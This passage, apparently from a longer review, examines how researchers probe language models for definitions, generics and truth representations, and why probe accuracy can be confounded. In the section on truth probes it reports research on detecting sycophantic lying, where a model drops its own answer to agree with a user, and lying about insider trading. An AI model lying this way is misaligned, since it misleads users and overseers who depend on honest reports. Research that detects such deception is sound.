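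Disabling part of a network might harm performance on definitions more than on regularities merely because the questions about definitions were harder. Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they study brain injuries, so they look for a *double dissociation*. Here that would mean finding one component whose loss mainly harms performance on definitions and another whose loss mainly harms performance on regularities, since a difference in difficulty cannot easily explain both results. The absence of harm is harder to interpret because other components can take over, as they partly did in GPT-2.

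Researchers have to test independent change in both directions. A model might still classify cars correctly after an edit to what it represents about radios, while an edit to its definition of "car" disturbs everything it represents about cars. Several groups have built tools for such tests, including ConceptEdit, a benchmark for editing the definitions of concepts.

### Whether a definition governs

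A model could have all five kinds of separation and still not use its definitions to classify things. A definition is a *governing definition* if changing it changes what the system counts as an instance. A model might store "A grandmother is a woman with a grandchild" in a separate component and repeat it on request, but identify grandmothers by hair colour, in which case the definition is not governing. Some of Lupyan's participants were in a similar position on trials where they classified 798 as odd despite being able to state the rule for even numbers.

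Conversely, a definition can control how a model sorts cases even if the model stores it in the same weights, and along the same directions, as thousands of ordinary facts. Governing is therefore a sixth property, independent of where the definition is stored.

As with the club that had its own use of "bachelor", the test is to change the definition and check whether the model's judgments change with it. If a competition for grandmothers defines the word as any woman over sixty, the model should accept a childless woman of seventy and reject a 39-year-old with a newborn grandchild. It should apply the same definition when it counts eligible entrants or drafts a rejection letter. A model that repeats the new definition but still accepts the 39-year-old has learned the wording but does not use it to decide who qualifies.

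This test shows only whether a model can follow a definition it has just been given. Researchers have to change the model's weights or hidden states to find out whether the definition it learned in training determines how it ordinarily uses "grandmother".

### What a score of 90% can hide

Testing on ordinary examples can make a system that ignores the definition look very good. Take 1,000 women, half of them grandmothers:

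| | Grey hair | Other hair |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmothers | 450 | 50 |
| Other women | 50 | 450 |

A system that calls all grey-haired women grandmothers, and no one else, is right about 450 grandmothers and 450 other women, so its accuracy is 90%. It is wrong about all 100 dissociating cases, which are the 50 grandmothers whose hair is not grey and the 50 grey-haired women who are not grandmothers. A system that follows the definition would score 100% both overall and on those 100 cases.

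Mixtures of the two strategies are even harder to notice. If a system is right about all the cases where hair and grandchildren agree, its overall accuracy is

accuracy = 0.9 + 0.1 × d

where d is the share of dissociating cases that it gets right. Going from complete reliance on hair to perfect use of the definition raises the overall score by only ten points. If just one woman in a hundred were a dissociating case, the whole difference would be a single point.

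Probes have the same problem. A probe trained to detect "grandmother" from the hidden states will also reach 90% accuracy if it picks up only hair colour. AUROC does not reveal the problem, since it is also 0.90. On the dissociating cases alone, AUROC would be 0, because the probe would rank every grey-haired woman without grandchildren above every grandmother.

One remedy is to use 250 women in each of the four groups, so that hair colour does not predict who is a grandmother. The grey-hair strategy then drops to 50% accuracy. Researchers should still report results for each group separately, because a system that calls everyone a grandmother would also score 50%.

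*Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to identify which capabilities a user's query requires. A prediction counted as correct only if it got three properties of the query right. The probes were correct on 94% of queries in the main test, but on only 60% of 220 queries with misleading surface cues. Three classifiers that saw only the text of the queries fell further, from 83–86% to 36–39%.

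So the probes relied partly on surface cues, but they also picked up something the simpler classifiers missed. The better evidence for this comes from the misleading queries, where the probes beat the best text classifier by 22 percentage points, compared with 8 on the main test.

### Probes that detect the format

Surface cues can account for a probe's perfect score. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether a language model has separate internal states for deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation). They gave 250 problems of each kind to Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, and trained a probe at every layer. The probe at layer 32 identified the mode of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

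However, each kind of problem came from a different benchmark. The abductive problems offered two answers and the others offered four, and the benchmarks differed in vocabulary and style. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also reached 100%. Both probes had the same labels, because each benchmark contained only one kind of problem.

Sahoo and colleagues then predicted each hidden state from the task's benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and retrained the probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

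The conclusion is stronger than this step supports. Because the benchmark and the mode of reasoning coincided perfectly, subtracting everything associated with the benchmark was bound to remove nearly everything a linear probe could use to identify the mode, including any genuine signal. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove real information, but they did not try the milder step of subtracting only the number of options and the response length. The experiment does show that the original 100% result was no evidence for separate modes of reasoning, because the design did not separate the effect of the mode from that of the benchmark.

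Their small steering experiment is more independent evidence. They took up to 15 problems that the model had got wrong and pushed its hidden states from one mode towards another. The model then solved 40% of the problems. With pushes of the same size in random directions, it solved 32% on average, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. That gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286, so the chosen direction may have had no special effect. With so few problems, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

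A study of definitions could easily repeat this mistake by taking its definitions from a dictionary and its regularities from an encyclopedia. Subtracting the effect of the source afterwards would not fix the problem, for the same reason that applies to Sahoo and colleagues' analysis. It is better to choose examples so that their source doesn't predict whether they are definitions or regularities.

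*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to a similar problem. Researchers testing whether a model's hidden states reveal that its answer will be correct often mix easy questions with questions about events after its training data ended. "Correct" then means almost the same as "before the cut-off", so a probe can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper adds dissociating cases, which are obscure questions about the earlier period that the model had probably met in training but still got wrong. If the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones among the older questions alone, the date cannot explain its success.

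### How much the wording gives away

Even when all the sentences come from one source, their wording may reveal the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a *floor*, the score that a classifier can reach from simple features of the input without using the language model at all. The *ceiling* is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. Garg then calculates how much of the gap between them the probe covers:

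share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, Garg revisited work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who had reported that language models represent the truth of a statement along a direction. To set the floor for probe scores, Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from each statement. These classifiers did little better than chance on most of the datasets. But they scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, because the wording of the numbers predicted which statements were true. A high probe score on those two sets is therefore almost no evidence about the model.

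The evidence was much stronger when the probes had to transfer to a new subject. Garg trained the text classifiers on the number statements and tested them on statements about Spanish–English translation, where they scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. The published probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer, which the wording of the number statements cannot explain. They covered (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the text classifiers' score and a perfect score of 1.

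The evidence for other published claims was weaker. Earlier researchers trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's hidden states, with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. Predictions from the conversation text alone had accuracies between 0.92 and 0.98. The conversations were role-play written to reveal those attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores can't establish whether the chatbot has an internal representation of the user.

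Garg's analysis of the board game Othello is close to the problem of definitions because it compares a rule with a shortcut. Players place black or white discs, and a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. A disc's original colour is a good guide to its current colour, but the current colour depends on the flips. A classifier that used who had placed each disc and ignored every flip labelled 80% of squares correctly. A simple probe on a network trained to play Othello was only 74% accurate at classifying squares as black, white or empty. These results give no reason to think the probe had found any information about the flips.

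A different set of labels gave the opposite result. When researchers labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a simple probe reached 99% accuracy, against a floor of 81%. The network did track the flips, but relative to the player whose turn it was. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher's labels don't match the distinctions the network represents. A model might, for instance, distinguish what can be revised from what cannot, or school knowledge from everyday knowledge, and a probe for "definition" would then detect that distinction only imperfectly.

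Floors have their own uncertainties. A better text classifier might raise the floor, which would reduce the share credited to the model.

### Controls for a test of definitions

To test whether a model distinguishes definitions from regularities, a researcher needs sentences of both kinds about the same subjects and in the same form, such as "Grandmothers have grandchildren" and "Grandmothers have grey hair." The sentences should leave out words such as "usually" and "by definition", because a classifier could sort them by those words alone. A classifier given only the text should then show how well the two kinds can still be told apart by their wording.

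Certainty is a less obvious confound. The definitions that come to mind first are familiar and have no exceptions, while most everyday regularities have some. A probe trained on such examples might detect how certain a statement is rather than whether it is a definition. The test therefore needs obscure definitions, such as "A chiliagon has a thousand sides", and regularities without exceptions, such as "Copper conducts electricity". It also needs false statements of both kinds, such as "Grandmothers have no children" and "Grandmothers have green hair", so that the probe cannot succeed by separating true from false.

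The researcher should also keep whole subjects out of the training set. If a probe trained on family terms still works on shapes and legal terms, it has probably found something more general than a list of words. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports several such checks together. It trained a probe to read the nationality of an assigned persona from a model's hidden states while the model dealt with academic text. The probe's accuracy was 97%, and it fell to 50% when the labels were shuffled at random, so the probe was not simply flexible enough to fit any labels. When the probe was trained on one family of prompts and tested on another, accuracy was above 84% in five of the six combinations and 59% in the other.

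One of their controls, a classifier given only the text, is harder to interpret. It scored 37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Garg takes a score that low as a sign that cues learned from the training examples suggest the wrong answers in the test examples. The text may therefore contain more information about nationality than the 37% suggests, and the probe's lead over this classifier does not reliably measure what the model adds.

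Experiments that intervene in a model need different controls. Steering experiments need the usual comparison with random directions and many more than 15 problems. Editing experiments need a comparison with an equally large change to some unrelated piece of knowledge, since any edit may do general damage. If a researcher edits the definition of "grandmother" and the model then makes more mistakes about grandmothers, bicycles and the capital of France, the edit has damaged the model and provides little evidence about how it stores definitions. The informative result would be that the model changes which women it counts as grandmothers, as the new definition requires, while its predictions about their hair stay the same.

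## Properties that belong to a kind and properties that are merely common

"Grandmothers have grandchildren" and "Grandmothers have grey hair" are both *generics*, general statements without a quantifier such as "all" or "most". English uses this form for both definitions and loose generalisations, so a learner can't tell them apart by form. People nevertheless treat some generics, such as "Dogs bark", as stating what belongs to a kind, and others, such as "Dogs wear collars", as reporting what is common. This distinction is similar to the one between definitions and regularities, though not the same, and researchers have tested language models on it.

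### Why a dog has four legs

In *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception*, Prasada and Dillingham (2006) reported six experiments on how people connect a kind of thing with its properties. They argued that people understand a dog to have four legs because it is a dog, which makes having four legs a *principled property* of dogs. A property that is common in a kind but not principled, such as being brown or wearing a collar, has only a *statistical* connection to the kind.

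People expect members of a kind to generally have its principled properties. They also accept the kind as an explanation for such a property ("it has four legs because it is a dog") and think something is wrong with a member that lacks it. A statistical property can be just as common, so people may expect it too. But "it is red because it is a barn" is an odd explanation, and nothing is wrong with a green barn.

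Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics*, tested whether people accept a thing's kind as the explanation for its properties. People rated statements from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and adding that they have wings because they are airplanes lowered the rating only to 2.6. The same addition lowered the rating for having passengers from 1.8 to 0.6.

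Children distinguish the two sorts of property early. Haward, Wagner and colleagues (2018), in *The development of principled connections and kind representations*, showed pictures to adults and to children aged four to seven, and asked whether something was wrong with, say, a watch that doesn't tell the time or a school bus that isn't yellow. Even the youngest group separated the two sorts as clearly as adults did. The "because" test gave a less clear result. When people explained a property in their own words, their most common explanation was to name the kind, even for statistical properties, though they did this more often for principled ones. This may be because an answer like "because they're school buses" can serve just to tell the listener which category to think about.

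Principled properties are close to definitional ones, and Haward and colleagues count a triangle's three sides among them. But some principled properties are not definitional, because a member of the kind can lack them. Having four legs is a principled property of dogs, yet a dog with three legs is still a dog.

| Generic | Does naming the kind explain the property? | What is something without the property? |
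|---|---|---|
| Cars have radios | Hardly | An ordinary car |
| Dogs have four legs | Yes | A dog with something wrong with it |
| Triangles have three sides | Yes | Not a triangle at all |

Philosophers have often used three-legged dogs to argue that "dog" has no definition, since these dogs lack a supposedly necessary feature. Prasada (1999), in *Conceptual representations of exceptions and atypical exemplars*, distinguished such exceptions from atypical members. A dog with an unusual coat is atypical, but a dog with three legs lacks something that dogs are supposed to have. Measuring similarity to a prototype would count both the coat and the missing leg as mismatched features.

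This also explains how four-year-olds can pass the tests while slightly older children accept a nice old man as a "grandpa" in Keil and Batterman's stories. The children in the picture task knew which properties a watch or a cow should have, but they didn't have to decide whether the thing in front of them counted as one.

### Prevalence and cue validity

Anyone who claims that a learner has grasped the principled–statistical contrast has to rule out two simpler explanations. *Prevalence* is how common a property is within a kind, and *cue validity* is how strongly the property indicates the kind:

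prevalence = P(property | kind)

cue validity = P(kind | property)

Researchers measure cue validity within a wider category. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, describe how the linguist Soo Hyun Ryu and colleagues did this for "Ducks lay eggs". For prevalence, they asked how likely a duck is to lay eggs, from 0 to 100. For cue validity, they asked how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck, from −3 to +3. Other participants rated how acceptable the generic was, also from −3 to +3. For generics that describe a feature, the ratings followed this rule:

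acceptability = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

P is prevalence and C is cue validity. At a prevalence of 10, raising cue validity from −1 to 2 raises the predicted rating from −2.47 to 0.71, from firm rejection to mild acceptance. At a prevalence of 90, the same change raises it only from 1.53 to 2.31. People accept a statement about a rare property if the property singles out the kind, which is why "Mosquitoes carry malaria" can sound true even though fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. The rule also separates "Lions have manes" from "Lions are male". Although more lions are male than have manes, only having a mane distinguishes lions from other animals.

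"Ducks lay eggs" is harder to explain. Only female ducks lay eggs, yet "Ducks are female" sounds wrong, even though at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. Cue validity doesn't explain the difference, because a female bird is about as likely to be a duck as an egg-laying bird is.

Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, offer an explanation that relies on prevalence and on what listeners already believe about other kinds. In their model, a generic is true if the prevalence p is above some threshold, but the listener doesn't know the threshold. A speaker chooses between uttering the generic and staying silent, depending on which would bring the listener's estimate closer to p. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the odds in favour of the generic come to

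(p / m)^λ

where m is the average prevalence that the listener expected beforehand and λ is how strongly the speaker prefers the more informative option. Suppose the listener thinks that half of all animal kinds lay eggs and that, in those kinds, half the members do. Then m is 0.25. For ducks p is 0.5, so with λ = 1 the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of "Ducks lay eggs". In nearly every kind of animal about half the members are female, so for "Ducks are female" m is also 0.5 and the odds are even. Malaria is rare among mosquitoes but even rarer among other insects, so that generic does well too.

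So a theory without principled properties can largely predict which generics people accept. It accounts less well for differences among the accepted ones. Tessler and Goodman report that people accept both "tigers are striped" and "mosquitoes carry malaria", but agree that being striped is one aspect of being a tiger and deny that carrying malaria is one aspect of being a mosquito. A language model could likewise accept and reject the same generics as people without distinguishing principled from statistical properties.

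### The argument that association is not enough

Prasada and others have argued that nobody could learn this contrast by association, and Hu and colleagues set out the argument before testing it. People distinguish "airplanes have wings" from "airplanes have passengers" even after researchers control for prevalence and cue validity, so the difference is more than one of frequency. The sentences have the same structure, so a learner couldn't get the difference from grammar either. A learner that only records which things occur together would therefore have nothing to learn the contrast from. It might not even be able to represent the contrast, because associations differ only in strength. In their work with children, Haward and colleagues raised the related question of how anyone gets from seeing what dogs are like to a view of what dogs are supposed to be like.

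The best evidence for built-in structure comes from invented kinds. Haward, Carey and Prasada (2021), in *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations*, introduced 510 adults to unfamiliar animals and artefacts, such as a furry creature called a "blick". Some participants read "It has fur because it is a blick", and others read "Almost all blicks have fur". All then saw a blick without fur and judged whether something was wrong with it. The "because" wording led people to think so, as did three other wordings that presented the property as principled. The "almost all" wording did not, although in a second experiment people who read it still accepted the generic "Blicks have fur".

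Participants had no evidence about what a normal blick should be like, yet they inferred one mark of a principled property from another. This counts against the idea that people learn each mark separately for each kind and property. It is weaker evidence that the contrast is innate, because the participants were adults with decades of experience of English. They could have learned from dogs and watches that "because it is a" goes with "something is wrong without it", and applied this rule to blicks.

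Sentences like "Dogs have four legs" don't mark the contrast, but other sentences do. "A dog has four legs" can be about dogs in general, while "A barn is red" sounds like a remark about one barn. People also write "dogs are supposed to have four legs". In their paper on children, Haward and colleagues suggested that hearing such sentences might help a learner. The 2021 paper replies that wording can't be the only source, because a speaker has to recognise a principled connection before expressing it. That is a good argument about the first people to draw the contrast, but a later learner can benefit from reading what they wrote. A language model is such a learner, so its success would show that the contrast can be recovered from human text, but not how humans came to have it.

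### From BERT to GPT-4

Hu and colleagues tested whether language models distinguish principled from statistical generics. They collected 208 generics, and 84 participants rated them for truth, truth with the "because" wording, prevalence and cue validity. The human results matched Prasada's earlier findings. Ratings of the "because" statements predicted whether a generic was principled or statistical, and controlling for prevalence weakened the prediction only slightly.

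They then examined eight models. For six of them (BERT, three of its relatives, GPT and GPT-2), they used *cosine similarity* to measure how closely the list of numbers the model computes for a word such as "airplanes" points in the same direction as the list for a property such as "have wings". Principled properties were closer to their kinds than statistical ones, as one would expect if the models had learned the contrast. But principled properties also tend to be more prevalent, and the difference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for prevalence. It remained marginally above zero only in ALBERT.

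GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead received the same "because" questions as the human participants. With prevalence controlled for, GPT-4's ratings strongly predicted which generics were principled (t = 5.18, where t is the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty), while GPT-3.5's barely did (t = 2.05). Across items, GPT-4's answers also correlated more strongly with the human judgements (0.61) than those of GPT-3.5 (0.49) or the BERT-type models (0.21 to 0.28).

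The design used by Hu and colleagues can't establish that the contrast emerges once a model is large enough, although they lean towards this view. The method changed along with the models. Cosine similarity measures how close "airplanes" is to "have wings", and a principled property need not be closer than a common one, whereas the direct question contains the word "because". BERT might hold information about the contrast that cosine similarity misses, and a probe trained on its hidden states could have found it. The comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 is cleaner, since both answered the same questions, but OpenAI has not published their sizes or training data. The models are also older than the paper's date suggests, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and Hu and colleagues had already presented the work at a 2024 conference.

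GPT-4's result is still a limited existence proof that a system that learned mainly by predicting text can give answers that follow the contrast and that prevalence doesn't explain. Whether this refutes the argument about association depends on whether a many-layered transformer counts as an associative learner. It is trained to predict what comes next, but the intermediate steps it learns can be much more complicated than a list of associated pairs and their strengths.

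### Ducks' eggs and car radios

In an October 2026 study, Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models direct questions: six open models with seven to nine billion parameters, four larger models, and two recent models that reason before answering. The most relevant question concerned what they call *characteristicness*. They told each model that some properties are characteristic of a kind while others are merely common, then asked it to rate a given property from −3 to +3.

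The items included 84 generics that Prasada and colleagues had previously sorted into seven types. All twelve models rated the principled types as more characteristic than the other types. But most principled properties are also very common, so prevalence alone could explain this result.

A harder comparison is between generics such as "Ducks lay eggs" and generics such as "Cars have radios". People judge the principled properties, such as laying eggs, to be slightly less common (69% on average, against 74%), so a model that rated properties by prevalence alone should get the order wrong. Seven of the twelve models rated the principled properties as more characteristic, even after controlling for each model's own prevalence estimates. The other five showed no significant difference, although Gemini 2.5 Flash fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). With only twelve generics of each type,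 the test could easily miss a real difference.

Model size doesn't explain which models passed. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B passed, but Llama 3.1 70B, with about ten times as many weights, tended in the wrong direction. The two reasoning models showed the largest differences, at about three points on the seven-point scale. They were also the newest and were trained differently from the others, so the study can't show whether reasoning, age or training was responsible.

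Passing this test shows that a model can apply the contrast when a prompt has just explained it, but not that the model separates definitions from regularities, because the principled group includes both "Ants are insects" and "Ducks lay eggs". A model could pass without representing that an ant must be an insect while an individual duck need not ever lay an egg.

### Truth matters more than being characteristic

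To find out whether models use the contrast without prompting, Abassy and colleagues looked at what predicts the models' acceptance of generics. They added 732 sentences that people had written online, adapted from the ConGen dataset, which Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) assembled in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*

How characteristic a property is of a kind did affect the models' acceptability ratings. For the items from older research that describe features, prevalence and cue validity explained only 3–24% of the variation in ratings from most of the larger and reasoning models. Adding ratings of how characteristic and how striking or dangerous the property is raised this to 33–50%, with nearly all the improvement coming from characteristicness. The models identified carrying malaria as alarming, but this didn't make them more likely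 to accept a generic, although some theories suggest it does for people.

For almost every model, the strongest predictor of whether it accepted a generic was whether it judged the generic to be factually accurate. This judgement and a judgement of whether the sentence claims too much together accounted for most of what the other factors explained. The models still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they rated as accurate, so they didn't simply equate accuracy with acceptability. They could also be stricter than people, who were nearly neutral about "Lions are male", while almost every model rejected it and rated it as inaccurate.

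So a model most likely accepts "Dogs have four legs" because it treats the sentence as true. The principled connection between dogs and having four legs also contributes, but largely by making the sentence seem more accurate. A researcher who used acceptance of generics to measure the difference between principled and statistical properties would mostly be measuring which sentences the model treats as true.

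Abassy and colleagues also steered the six smaller models. For each factor, they found a direction in the hidden states that tracked the model's ratings of that factor while holding the other factors constant. They then pushed the hidden states along that direction as the model judged whether a generic was acceptable. Pushing towards "characteristic" raised the acceptability rating in all six models, by 0.18 to 1.52 points per unit, while random directions changed it by at most 0.11. Truth again had the largest effect in five models, at up to 2.50 points, and roughly tied with cue validity in the sixth.

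Pushing along the direction for claiming too much, where a high number counts against the sentence, lowered acceptability in every model. This is evidence that these directions don't just encode "answer with a high number", which was possible because most of the questions used the same scale.

The pushes were large compared with the differences between real sentences. For a more realistic test, the researchers moved sentences with low ratings on a factor to the position of highly rated ones along that factor's direction, and vice versa. For truth, this changed acceptability by up to 1.8 points. For characteristicness, the change ranged from nothing in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.40 in Qwen3-8B. An ordinary push towards "characteristic" had the largest effect in Llama 3.1 8B, even though that model had failed the comparison between ducks' eggs and car radios. Its characteristicness direction influences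 its answers but may not track exactly what Prasada meant by a principled property.

### Exceptions

Someone who understands "Dogs have four legs" as a generic can still believe it after learning about a three-legged dog. If they read it as "All dogs have four legs", they would have to give it up, and they couldn't distinguish it from "Triangles have three sides" by whether it allows exceptions.

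Language models may favour "all" even for properties that have exceptions. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues took generics from ConGen, put "all", "most" or "some" in front of each, and recorded which word made the property least surprising to three Mistral models. "All" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of the sentences, and "some" for about 18%. The researchers thought that "all" came up more often than the number of statements without exceptions would justify, though they would need more detailed labels to be sure. Many people make the same mistake when they agree that all ducks lay eggs.

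Reasoning tasks give a more direct measure. In *default reasoning*, a person draws a conclusion from a generic and withdraws it on learning that the case is an exception. People told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, until they learn that Tweety is a penguin. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of this kind. In one, dogs are hairy and have four legs, but Fido is a dog with three legs. A good reasoner should still infer that Fido is hairy, since being an exception in one respect doesn't make him an exception in others. On the 15 least controversial patterns, the best models gave the expected answer about 96% of the time. Some versions used made-up words such as "zarpies", so the models couldn't rely only on remembered facts.

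These high scores are less impressive given the results of a second test, in which the models had to judge whether a conclusion follows *deductively*, meaning that the premises guarantee it. "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "All cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", but not if the first premise is the generic "Cats are cute", which allows exceptions. On this simplest pattern, the 28 models answered "yes" an average of about 75% of the time with either premise. Models that did better on the default-reasoning test also tended to be worse at rejecting deductive conclusions from generics. Some may have read the generic as a universal claim, while others may have tended to answer "yes" whatever the question. Either would produce good scores on a default-reasoning test where "yes" is usually correct.

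Asking models to reason step by step often made them less accurate. Among those that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, although both versions of GPT-4o that Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested improved. In some of the written reasoning that led to wrong answers, the model treated an exception as refuting the generic. A real four-sided triangle would refute the claim that triangles have three sides, but an exception like Fido doesn't refute a generic.

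## Truth by definition and truth by fact inside the model

Abassy and colleagues found that a model's acceptance of a generic depends mostly on whether it treats the sentence as true. Other researchers have looked for representations of truth in models' hidden states. Their methods can help show whether a model represents "A triangle has three sides" and "Paris is the capital of France" as true in the same way.

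### Finding a truth direction

Researchers find a truth direction by training a probe to separate the hidden states of true statements from those of false ones. The probe's weights give the direction, and the probe assigns a higher probability of truth to statements whose hidden states lie further along it.

A probe can do very well on one set of statements without detecting truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on these statements. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked false statements above true ones (AUROC near 0). A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would produce the same results. From the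 middle layers onwards, the probes worked on both forms.

The earlier paper *Truth is Universal* (2024) explained such failures with two directions, one that tracks truth in every sentence and one that reverses when the sentence contains a negation. It presented the first as a general truth direction that also works on new topics and new types of statement, but allowed that truth might occupy more than two dimensions. Poulis and colleagues found that the two directions mattered about equally at layer 12, the layer that paper had examined, but that the general one became dominant in later layers. Conclusions about how a model encodes truth can therefore depend on the layer studied.

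### Training on definitions and testing on facts

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) directly compares truth by definition with truth by fact. Its dataset, FLEED, covers five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The first four types each have about 1,200 statements, half true and half false. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote these statements, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. In one definitional pair, a triangle has three or four sides, and in one empirical pair, humans have 23 or 24 pairs of chromosomes. The ethical type uses 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an older dataset.

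The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. For most types of statement, the researchers inserted the statement as the model's reply to a user who had asked for a fact. They averaged the hidden states at layer 33 over the reply, which gave 8,192 numbers per statement. They then trained a probe on each type and tested it on the others.

A probe trained only on definitional statements separated true from false empirical statements with an AUROC of 0.99. Transfer was also strong among the other types, but probes trained on the five types scored only about 0.55 on *sycophantic lying*, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. So in this model, truth by definition and truth by fact are much closer to each other than either is to this kind of honesty.

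The 0.99 is a best case, because the researchers chose the layer and probe type that transferred best across these same types. Shared wording may also have raised the score. The instructions to Gemini suggested four ways to make a statement false, including adding "not" or "no". If a quarter of the false statements contained such a word and none of the true ones did, a classifier using only those words would have an AUROC of 0.625 on every type. That is far below 0.99, but Ying and colleagues don't report how well a classifier could do from the text alone, so other shared cues may have contributed.

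A more serious possibility is that the probes detect how probable the model considers a text to be. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to pick correct answers on questions where the model gave a wrong answer higher probability. On new questions, these probes did worse than a baseline that used only the probability of the answer's text. Probes trained only to rank wrong answers by probability still beat that baseline at choosing correct answers on two of the datasets. Yu and colleagues conclude that the directions such probes learn track the probability the model gives an answer, which usually correlates with correctness. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) also suggests that familiarity matters, since truth probes became less reliable as rewording made statements less like ordinary text.

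In FLEED, truth and expectation are hard to separate. The researchers asked Gemini for basic, widely known facts, and the false version of such a fact is usually less expected than the true one. A probe could therefore transfer from statements about triangles to statements about chromosomes by detecting how unexpected they are instead of whether they are true. To rule this out, a researcher would need to test the probe on common misconceptions, which are false but expected, and on true statements that few people would expect.

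### What the labels leave untested

All these probes separate true statements from false ones, and none separates definitions from facts, so the high transfer score doesn't show whether the model represents that second distinction. Testing this would require a probe trained to classify statements as definitions or facts, with controls for format and wording.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) reports a small study that probed Gemma 3 4B for coherence rather than truth. The 85 prompts included coherent statements, paradoxes, and contradictions such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Probes distinguished coherent from incoherent prompts with 79% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, but plots of the hidden states showed no clean clusters for the different kinds of incoherence. Lee didn't compare definitions with facts.

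Quine's problem also applies to FLEED's labels. The dataset counts "Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O" as true by definition, although chemists had to discover it. Its standard example of an empirical truth is that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, a fact that helped define the degree Celsius until 1954. Because the empirical statements are uncontroversial facts, the dataset is a poor test of regularities with exceptions, such as "Cars have radios".

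### Removing one direction to find the next

High transfer does not show that definitional truth lacks a direction of its own, because a probe returns a single direction even when many would work. To look for others, Ying and colleagues used *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove information such as gender from the numbers that represent words. It has four steps:

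1. Train a linear probe for the property, which gives a direction w.
2. Remove the part of every hidden state that lies along w:

   h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

3. Train a new probe on what is left.
4. Repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.

After the second step, w · h′ is 0 for every statement, so the old probe can no longer distinguish between them. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. INLP removes only information that linear probes can use. In an experiment on gender in word representations, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

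Ying and colleagues applied INLP in stages, starting with the directions that the most domains share. The domains are the five types of truth and several kinds of lying.

| Statements used to train the probes | Directions removed |
|---|---|
| All domains together | 5 |
| Fictional, logical, empirical and definitional | 3 |
| Definitional, empirical and fictional | 6 |
| Each domain separately | 4 per domain |

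The first direction learned from all domains had high accuracy in each one, from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test of lying about insider trading. After removing the shared directions, the researchers could still train probes that did well on their own domain, but most of these probes were close to chance on the other domains.

Definitional and empirical truth therefore share many directions in the model, but each also has some of its own. A definitional probe could not detect empirical truth so well if the two signals were unrelated, and a single truth signal would leave no directions specific to either type.

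The number of directions is much less informative. The paper's appendix lists a different sequence of shared directions (5, 3, 4 and 10). INLP can also take many rounds to remove one property. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) showed this for gender, where one well-chosen projection did about as well as 35 rounds. If truth raises two of the numbers in a hidden state, the first probe may rely on one and the second on the other, so one distinction produces two directions.

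A truth direction that works only for definitions may reflect their vocabulary or topics rather than anything special about definitions. In a later experiment, Ying and colleagues used the same procedure on collections of ordinary facts and found a direction specific to one of them, about chemical elements. Splitting the empirical statements by subject would show how specific a direction can be because of topic alone.

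### Erasing one kind of truth

INLP often removes more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023), whose name stands for "least-squares concept erasure", gives a formula that does the job in one step. It rests on a proof that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same average hidden state. The method makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. It first rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes the direction that separates the groups, and finally undoes the rescaling. With two groups, such as true and false, this comes to

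r(h) = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

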